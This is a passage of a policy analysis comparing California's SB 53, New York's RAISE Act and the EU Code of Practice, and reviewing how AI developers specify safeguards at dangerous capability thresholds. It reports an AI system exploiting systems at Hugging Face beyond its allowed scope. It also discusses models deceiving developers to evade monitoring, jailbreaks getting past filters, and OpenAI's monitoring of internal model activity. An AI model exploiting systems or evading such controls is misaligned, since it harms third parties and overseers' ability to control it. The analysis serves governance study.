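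The two states share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, in either case only if someone dies or is physically injured, and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

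A safeguard can therefore fail badly without triggering a report. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, neither law's incident deadline would apply. Other companies could learn the most from these failures, because they would still have time to improve their own defences.

When a developer reports an incident, neither act requires the state to warn other developers that use the same type of safeguard. New York's office can share the report with other government bodies, but the public has no right to see it under the state's freedom of information law.

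The states also differ slightly on risks from internal use. Large developers must send both states a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses the other schedule and informs the state in California, but New York has to agree to it.

### Penalties and registration in New York

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The original act set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers, and private citizens can't sue under the act.

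New York, unlike California, also requires large developers to register. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the programme's running costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information or the model's owner changes. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

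The act requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but nothing about safety. Although this looks a little like a licence, a developer with no working safeguards could fill in the form as easily as one with excellent safeguards. The requirement's main benefits are that officials know whom to call and have money to pay their staff.

### Can New York's new office decide what safeguards must do?

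The new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It got its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's power to make rules "broad". The provision, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional requirements to report or publish information. The examples are information gathered after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. The provision does not mention thresholds, mitigations or how well a safeguard must work.

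The first sentence still gives DIGIT some influence over what companies write about safeguards. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer applies mitigations, and DIGIT could define how much detail is enough. It could require every framework to include each safeguard's measured failure rate, the test that produced the figure and how many hours testers spent on it.

A rule that capped the failure rate at 1% would be much harder to defend. The act contains no duty to keep failures below any level, so the rule would add a new duty instead of implementing an existing one. The legislature also said it intended to create more transparency, and the second sentence of the rulemaking provision concerns only information.

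In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that the state's Public Health Council had adopted under a general rulemaking power. The restrictions covered many indoor public places, and the council had adopted them after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a law. The court ruled that the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same argument against a rule capping failure rates, and could add that lawmakers had repealed a ban on unsafe releases.

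Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Senate, proposed a bill in May 2026 to require minimum standards for frameworks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would give DIGIT until 1 July 2028 to adopt them. The bill suggests that Gounardes didn't expect DIGIT to set minimum standards without further legislation, though DIGIT may already have the power to do so, and the bill may only turn that option into a duty.

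The better reading is that DIGIT can decide how much developers must disclose about their safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards must be. The same limit would apply to a "kill switch" for shutting down a model in an emergency, which Hochul said in September 2026 the state could investigate. DIGIT could probably require companies to disclose whether they have one, but it would have much more trouble ordering every company to build one. It could also recommend that the legislature require one.

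Disclosure rules could still help with the readiness problem. DIGIT could ask each developer when it expects to cross its next threshold and how long the safeguards will take, which would reveal any gap while there was still time to close it. DIGIT could probably ask for full copies of frameworks, since the act permits companies to redact documents they publish and doesn't mention documents they send to the office.

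California has no equivalent power. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules that let developers report incidents under a federal system instead of the state's. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can adopt them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change those definitions by rule. This would have allowed changes to which companies the law covered, but not to what their safeguards had to achieve.

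Ziosi and colleagues treat more detailed frameworks as an open choice. To get them, California officials would have to rely on guidance, persuasion or lawsuits over noncompliant frameworks. In November 2026, a state report recommended that California set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

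### The EU Code and the two state laws

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safeguard? | The signatory, following measures drafted by independent experts | The large developer | The large developer, which must describe it "in detail" |
| What level does the text set? | "Appropriate" and robust against attack, with no maximum failure rate | None | None |
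| Who may change it? | The signatory, which must send the AI Office the new framework and its reasons | The developer, which must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | The developer, under the same 30-day rule |
| What makes it binding? | Article 55 of the AI Act, since the Code itself is voluntary | A duty to follow the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The same duty, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

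The Code requires more of a developer's framework than California or New York does, but breaking a promise in the framework has more direct legal consequences in the two states. The Attorney General in California or New York could sue the developer in the earlier example, which promised 200 hours of outside testing and stopped after 50, over the broken promise alone. In Europe, that developer would have departed from a voluntary code, and the AI Office would still have to show that the developer had violated Article 55.

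If the developer had promised only 50 hours of testing, the states would have no broken promise to sue over. The AI Office could still ask whether 50 hours was enough, because Article 55 requires testing that reflects the state of the art, whatever the developer has promised.

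## What happens under each law if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready?

If a developer's safeguards aren't ready, it can avoid the danger by keeping the model out of use until they work. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to doing this whenever they find the risk unacceptable. California and New York leave the decision to the developer, unless it has promised in its own framework to hold the model back.

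In March 2027, when all three laws apply, a large developer finishes training a new model. In its tests, novices using the model get much further with the work needed for a biological weapon than novices who have only the internet. This puts the model above a threshold in the developer's framework, which promises "appropriate safeguards" for any such model. The developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a filter, but testers easily get round both, and nobody has shown that anything else works. The company wants to sell the model in Europe and the United States from April, and its engineers want to start using it to write code straight away.

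### A company that has signed the Code

Under Commitment 4, the company must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable before proceeding. Measure 4.1 lets the company write its own criteria, but it must apply them to each risk and to the overall risk, and justify its claim that they keep both acceptable. In this case, the criteria allow a model above the biological threshold if it has appropriate safeguards. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose. It is hard to call a filter suitable if testers easily get past it.

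The company must also leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of what it can already do, or attackers find ways round the safeguards. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Suppose the criteria allowed 1 successful attack in 100 attempts, and the company thought attackers might become twice as successful within a few months. It would then need a measured rate of 1 in 200 or lower. A filter that let through 1 in 150 would fail despite meeting the original limit, and the filter in this case lets through many more than that.

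Under Measure 4.2, the company may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until it finds the risks acceptable. It must keep the model off the market or restrict it as far as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. The company therefore cannot launch in April unless it finds a better safeguard that passes the assessment. It might be able to sell to a small group of vetted customers in the meantime, but only if it can show that this restriction makes the risk acceptable.

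The engineers can't simply start using the model either, because the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. The company might reasonably conclude that a few vetted programmers are unlikely to build a biological weapon, but it would still have to consider whether someone could steal the model. It also couldn't base its assessment only on the filtered version it plans to sell, because the Code covers versions with few or no safeguards too.

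A sensible reading of the ban on further development is that the company must stop making the model more capable but can continue safety work. Read literally, the ban would also stop the company from training the model to refuse more requests. That can't be the intention, since the same measure requires the company to add safeguards.

The company may also have had to act before March. Measure 4.2 applies once a signatory can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. If tests during training had shown in December that the model was approaching the threshold, the company would have had three more months to work on the problem.

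All this depends on the company judging its own model honestly. If it declared the risk acceptable and launched anyway, it would have to give the AI Office a detailed justification, including its safety margin and the conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. Even an interim Model Report would have to include this justification. The Office could then challenge the decision, but probably only after customers had the model.

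### A provider that has not signed

If the developer had refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, Article 55 would still require it to mitigate the risk, but that article has no equivalent of Measure 4.2. The Code is voluntary, so launching without following the measure would not in itself break the law, though the Commission could cite the Code as evidence of what a careful company would do.

The Commission has a more direct power over both signatories and non-signatories. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to:

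- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU;
- mitigate a risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first power is little use here because it doesn't cover Article 55. The second, which lets the Commission ask for safeguards such as a better filter, requires an evaluation under Article 92. That would take time, though the evaluators could start from the developer's own results. The third lets the Commission ask a company to withdraw the model without an evaluation, as long as it considers the request "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, and a provider would probably argue that withdrawal, as the harsher measure, needs at least as much evidence.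 A court might well agree.

Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can evaluate models before release.

The AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission makes a request. The developer might offer to keep the model off the market until an outside team had failed to break the filter in 200 hours of attempts. The Commission could make that commitment binding and close the case. The developer would then have a much more specific legal duty than anything in Article 55, even if it had not signed the Code.

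The Commission has to know about the danger before it can act, and a company that hasn't signed the Code has not promised to send it a Model Report. Internal use is even harder to control, because the Commission's power to restrict a model covers only its availability on the market, and the developer could argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model it keeps for research. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

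### California and New York without a promise to wait

Neither state's law has a rule like Measure 4.2 or a power like Article 93, and a shutdown power proposed in California is not yet law. Both laws require a framework to describe how the developer reviews its mitigations "as part of the decision" to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. But neither law dictates the decision, so the developer could review its filter, conclude that it doesn't work, and launch the model anyway.

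The developer would have to summarise the risk assessment and its results honestly in its transparency report, so readers should learn that the model had crossed the biological threshold. It could redact details to protect public safety, but it couldn't claim that the filter worked. It wouldn't have to file an incident report, because a worrying result in an ordinary capability test doesn't meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident.

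For internal use, the developer would only have to send the states its regular summary of any risk assessment, and the public would not see that summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement late in the process, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither act would give officials the power to order the developer to stop, even if they found the summary alarming.

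The promise of "appropriate safeguards" is therefore the main legal obstacle. Either state's Attorney General could argue that a developer breaks its framework by launching with a filter it knows to be ineffective, because such a filter is not appropriate. The developer would reply that it used the best filter available and never promised that the filter would work. If the framework defined "appropriate" as "the best currently available", the developer would probably win.

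The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, expressly preserves duties and remedies under existing law, so victims of an attack might sue the developer for negligence. The threat of a lawsuit could persuade a company to wait, but the lawsuit itself would come after the attack.

### If the framework promises to hold the model back

Now suppose the framework says that the company will not sell or internally use a model above the threshold until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Letting the engineers use the model in March or launching it in April would then break the law in both states. Proving a violation would require showing only that the testers hadn't confirmed that the filter works, not that it was inadequate.

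The penalty might not deter the company. If the courts treated the launch as a single first violation in each state, the company would pay at most $2 million, about a day and a half of revenue from a model that brought in $10 million a week.

Neither act provides for a court order to take the model off the market. The attorneys general might be able to get one under general laws against unlawful business practices, but they would first have to learn of the violation. That would be easy for a public launch and much harder for internal use. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement in California to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

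### If the developer changes the framework first

The developer could also avoid the violation by deleting its promise. It could publish a new framework without the promise on 1 April, justify the change by saying that a competitor has released a similar model, and launch on 2 April. Publishing the change before the launch would avoid any argument about which version applied. As long as the developer followed its own update procedure and told the truth, it would probably have complied with both laws, even though the model would be just as dangerous as it was in March.

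The change would at least be public. Employees might protest, customers might leave, and journalists would ask why the company had dropped its promise just when it mattered. Some companies would rather delay a launch than face that, but the law leaves that choice to each company.

A signatory to the EU Code would find this harder. It could rewrite its criteria to make refusal training sufficient, but it would have to send the AI Office the new version and explain the change. It would also have to justify its claim that the new criteria kept the risk acceptable, just after its own tests had shown that the refusals didn't work. Changing the framework would not affect Article 55 or the Commission's power to restrict the model.

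### The bans that California and New York dropped

Lawmakers in both states had passed stricter rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the New York State Senate's original RAISE Act, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would both have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass-casualty attacks with biological weapons.

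| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate ones | Implement appropriate ones to prevent unreasonable risk | Follow the company's own framework |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Illegal | Illegal | No rule |
| Internal use at unreasonable risk | Illegal, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Illegal, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance | No rule |
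| Court order against a violation | The Attorney General may seek one | The Attorney General may seek one | Neither act mentions one |

Either ban would probably have stopped the April launch. Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk", but a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon and has no working safeguard is about as clear an example as a court is likely to see. The engineers could have kept testing the model, but they couldn't have used it to write ordinary code. The company couldn't have avoided either ban by rewriting its framework, because the bans didn't depend on what it had promised.

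SB 1047 would also have applied much earlier, requiring a developer to have a written safety protocol before it started training. The protocol would have had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. If training took five months, the developer in this case would have specified its safeguards by October 2026. The safeguards might still have failed, but the engineers would have had five months to discover the problem. Neither state's current law requires a company to specify its safeguards before training.

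A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a company could have fully followed its own protocol and still broken the law. But the comparison with other developers might have protected a company with a weak filter if its competitors' filters were equally weak.

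The original RAISE Act had a possible loophole for this case. It held a developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if, among other things, the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. A developer could argue that no known measure would have stopped the attacker, though the obvious reply is that a safety protocol can include keeping the model off the market.

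### Arguments for dropping the bans

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. This objection supports extending a ban to more models rather than having no ban. SB 53 has the same gap, since it uses the same computing power threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. SB 1047 would at least have required a state agency to update its thresholds every year from 2027.

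Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting. That is a fair criticism of the bill's paperwork, which developers would have had to complete for harmless models too. It is a weaker criticism of the ban, which would have applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That risk can arise outside high-risk settings, since a novice can ask an ordinary chatbot for help with a pathogen.

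His third objection was that regulation should be based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In the invented case, the evidence comes from the developer's own tests of the model it wants to sell, so a regulator seems to have little reason to wait for more.

Vagueness is a more serious problem. Suppose releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 50,000 people. That is an average of five deaths a year, and the model might save more lives through medical research. One court might consider the risk reasonable, while another might reject any avoidable chance of so many deaths. The developer would have to guess which view would prevail, and after an attack a court might be inclined to think the danger had been obvious. Governor Hochul similarly complained that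 the original RAISE Act lacked specificity.

Supporters of SB 1047 could answer that courts already apply a reasonable care standard to new products, and that the bill told courts what to consider. That helps in clear cases like the hypothetical one, but a developer with a partly effective filter would still have had little guidance. Lawmakers could have kept the ban and asked an agency to define unreasonable risk more precisely, or they could have written a narrower ban on releasing any model above a biological threshold until outside testers had confirmed its safeguards.

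Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul also wanted New York's law to match California's and create "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Companies benefit from one set of rules, but New York was willing to differ from California on other points, since it kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and added a registration system.

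Politics also mattered. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI was among the opponents of SB 1047, which would have imposed a form of liability on developers. In New York, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, and MultiState reports that the compromise that followed dropped the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

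New York may bring back part of the old standard. Gounardes's bill on minimum standards, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would require the state's new AI office to write rules that "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials would have to decide what "unreasonable" means before a company launched a model, which would address much of the complaint about vagueness. The bill is still in committee, and its deadline for the rules falls more than a year after the launch in the invented case.

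## Do developers specify their safeguards before they need them?

Leading developers describe their safeguards fairly well for dangers their models already pose, but much less well for the next level of danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's model Astra reached a threshold for cyberattack ability before the company had published any specification of the safeguards for that threshold. Anthropic once promised to have adequate safeguards ready at each new level or stop, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so regardless of what its competitors do.

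### Safeguards for the highest thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is a voluntary framework. OpenAI sets out its own approach in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in version 3.1. The table shows what the companies say they will do at some of their highest thresholds. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it already uses.

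| Framework | Threshold | Safeguard | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with novel biological or chemical weapons | "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", for a wider range of uses | Names existing protections as a minimum |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | "moonshot R&D for security", logs of all critical development work, alignment tests | Names projects, with few measurable targets |
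| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical" level in biology, cyber and AI self-improvement | "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards | Leaves the safeguards for later |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Highest tier for weapons, cyber and loss of control | "appropriate safety mitigations" | Ties no safeguard to a tier |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Misuse risks | "Security Level 2+" | Names a level of protection against theft |

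Anthropic is most specific about a lower threshold, where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of biological or chemical weapons. It promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier system for screening users' prompts and the model's answers. An outsider with access to both generations of filter could test this promise by running the same attacks on each. Anthropic also promises rewards for people who find ways around the filters. But its models have already reached this threshold. The company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having done so in September 2026.

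For novel weapons, Anthropic's policy has one column for what the whole industry should do and another for what Anthropic plans to do. The industry column calls for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of RAND's five levels. In its own column, Anthropic promises only safeguards of ASL-3 strength, applied to more kinds of request, and some advice to policymakers. The two columns show that Anthropic thinks the danger calls for more than it has committed to do. This is unusually candid and gives outsiders a standard to measure Anthropic against, but the policy doesn't specify what its engineers should build.

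One of Anthropic's plans for automated AI research has a clear test. The company wants its staff to become better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. It would be harder to tell whether Anthropic had achieved most of the others, such as an "eyes on everything" state for internal development. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

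Google DeepMind's new security level builds on RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Outsiders can compare such a level with RAND's published descriptions. However, it covers theft of the model, not misuse by customers who persuade the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

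### How OpenAI met its Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two main levels. At the "High" level, a model could significantly increase existing dangers, and the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. An appendix gives examples of these safeguards. At the "Critical" level, a model could create a new kind of danger, and safeguards must be in place even during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any safeguards for the Critical level. It promised to stop developing any model that reached that level until it had specified them.

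Almost 16 months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new forms of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It said it was setting up isolated test environments, strengthening protection for the model's weights, tightening limits on network access, and pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

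Some of this work had started a little earlier, after OpenAI's AI (not Astra) exploited systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks after the incident. It had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a "significant number" of other tasks involving Astra were waiting for a more secure environment.

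OpenAI's new monitoring system is specific enough that an outside team could test it by staging a break-in and timing the response. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it generates, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert indicates that a model may have broken through a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches.

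Within a few weeks of needing the system, OpenAI could say what the system inspected, how fast people had to respond and roughly what it cost. This undercuts the argument that developers can describe safeguards for future models only in general terms. Some of those details depended on what engineers learned from the incident, but OpenAI could have published a provisional response time in 2025 without those lessons.

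The promise to halt had some effect. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer should expect this if it starts on a safeguard late and holds the model back in the meantime. But OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, which a strict reader of the framework might have expected it to do.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted access to those tools and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws.

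OpenAI also said publicly that, after testing its older safeguards retrospectively, it believed the ones protecting its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, it already had an effective safeguard but was not using it where the danger arose. Before the incident, its monitoring had focused on the internal uses it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. A specification therefore needs to define where a safeguard applies as well as how strong it is.

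OpenAI did better with biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it described the safeguards, expert advice and security controls it was preparing. It had more warning that time, and its framework already described the kinds of safeguard it would need at that threshold.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, linked each level of capability to the safeguards it would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

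Anthropic also specified some safeguards early, publishing its plans for ASL-3 on its policy updates page in October 2024. The plans included four layers of defence against misuse: different access for different users, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. They also listed many security measures, including fake model weights to lure intruders and a requirement that several people approve any access to the real ones. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 about seven months later, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The plans were explicitly non-binding and gave no maximum failure rate, but they are a good example of early specification.

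Meanwhile, the policy was becoming less precise. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with the results those safeguards should achieve. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous capability, which was meant to give warning before the capability arrived. The company explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be, and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. In March 2025, it abandoned a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

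On 14 May 2025, eight days before ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but a standard that a company can narrow days before it applies is a weak guide for the engineers who have to meet it, and outsiders had little time to question the reasoning.

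The central promise remained through these changes. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

### The February 2026 revision

Version 3.0 ended that commitment in its old form. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if a careful company stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.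 Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's second reason for dropping the old system of levels was that it found specifying a list of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid". The policy now sets out what a developer should be able to show, for example that small groups of users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and leaves open how the developer shows it. This avoids committing the company to an outdated filter, but it gives engineers less to start building from.

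Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar model.

Anthropic has kept some commitments to delay a model able to automate AI research, but they depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Anthropic's duty to pause used to apply regardless of what it knew about its rivals, but now applies only if it has good evidence about them. It admits that it often won't have enough information. Two or three secretive competitors could keep both commitments from ever taking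 effect. In April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remains free to pause anyway.

Critics don't accept that competition justified the change. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February revision, according to The Next Web. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

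The disagreement is about what a lone pause would achieve. If competitors would carry on, Anthropic is right that the pause might not make a catastrophe less likely. But a public promise can also put pressure on other companies and on governments, and it gives employees something to hold managers to. Those benefits are largest when competitors are tempted to cut corners, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from the promise. In the earlier policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, but pausing remained the default until the new policy made it the exception.

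The revision adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which may help with building safeguards early. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and protection against misuse, and Anthropic grades itself on them. Anthropic calls them public goals, "not hard commitments", and says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it. By April 2026, it had launched its ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of starting them with more detailed goals. Work on those projects can begin before a model crosses any threshold, whereas the old policy mainly set out what had to be true once a model had crossed one.

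### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

A developer applies safeguards only once someone decides that the model needs them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it.

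In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can supply expertise that a well-funded team could otherwise get only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Nobody can test this directly without designing such a weapon, so the company has to infer it from safer tasks and expert opinion. It had revised the threshold that May to better match the danger it was worried about.

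In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The doubt matters more for readiness, because a test can be accurate for today's model and still give no warning about the next one. The company would then discover that it needs stronger safeguards only after the next model exists.

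Anthropic has had even more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It redefined the threshold that month, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. There are now two ways to cross it, one of which is for AI to help double the rate of AI progress. Suppose better methods and more computing power normally make AI development nine times more effective each year. Crossing the threshold would then require about two years of normal progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), in one year.

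The July revision covers a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress, such as growth in computing power, slow down. If the overall rate stays at ninefold, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown might continue to cancel out the speed-up, so there may be no dramatic change. That reasoning is defensible, but a company's models could then do most of its research while its strongest commitments remain inactive. Anthropic must have an outsider review its risk reports only if the same threshold is crossed and it has redacted the reports heavily. Otherwise, outside review depends on the company's choice or, since April 2026, on a request from the trust.

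OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, notes that self-improvement was the only tracked danger for which the GPT-5.5 report listed no outside evaluators. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level either by being a superhuman AI researcher or by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for "several months". The critique objects that OpenAI has not defined "several months" or how to compare one generation of models with another. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that its models can complete tasks that would take a person two months, with a 50% success rate.

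A limit like that would be easier to check and harder for a company to reinterpret. It would still be a proxy for a model's ability to improve its successors, since a model might do well on long tasks in a test without having that ability, or have it and do poorly on the test.

Companies sometimes act cautiously when they are unsure how dangerous a model is. OpenAI imposed its new controls on Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, more than three weeks before it concluded that it had. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6 because it was uncertain, although it had decided that the model was below the threshold that required one. Acting before they are certain shortens the delay between a dangerous capability and the response, but managers decide whether to do so each time, under whatever commercial pressure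 they face.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Lily Stelling, who led the comparison of company practices with the Code's third draft, also worked with other researchers on *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be deadly. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so all twelve fell short on some of the same criteria.

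A score like this rates only documents, and a framework with a precise but dangerously high limit could do well on some criteria. The scoring also predates the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks.

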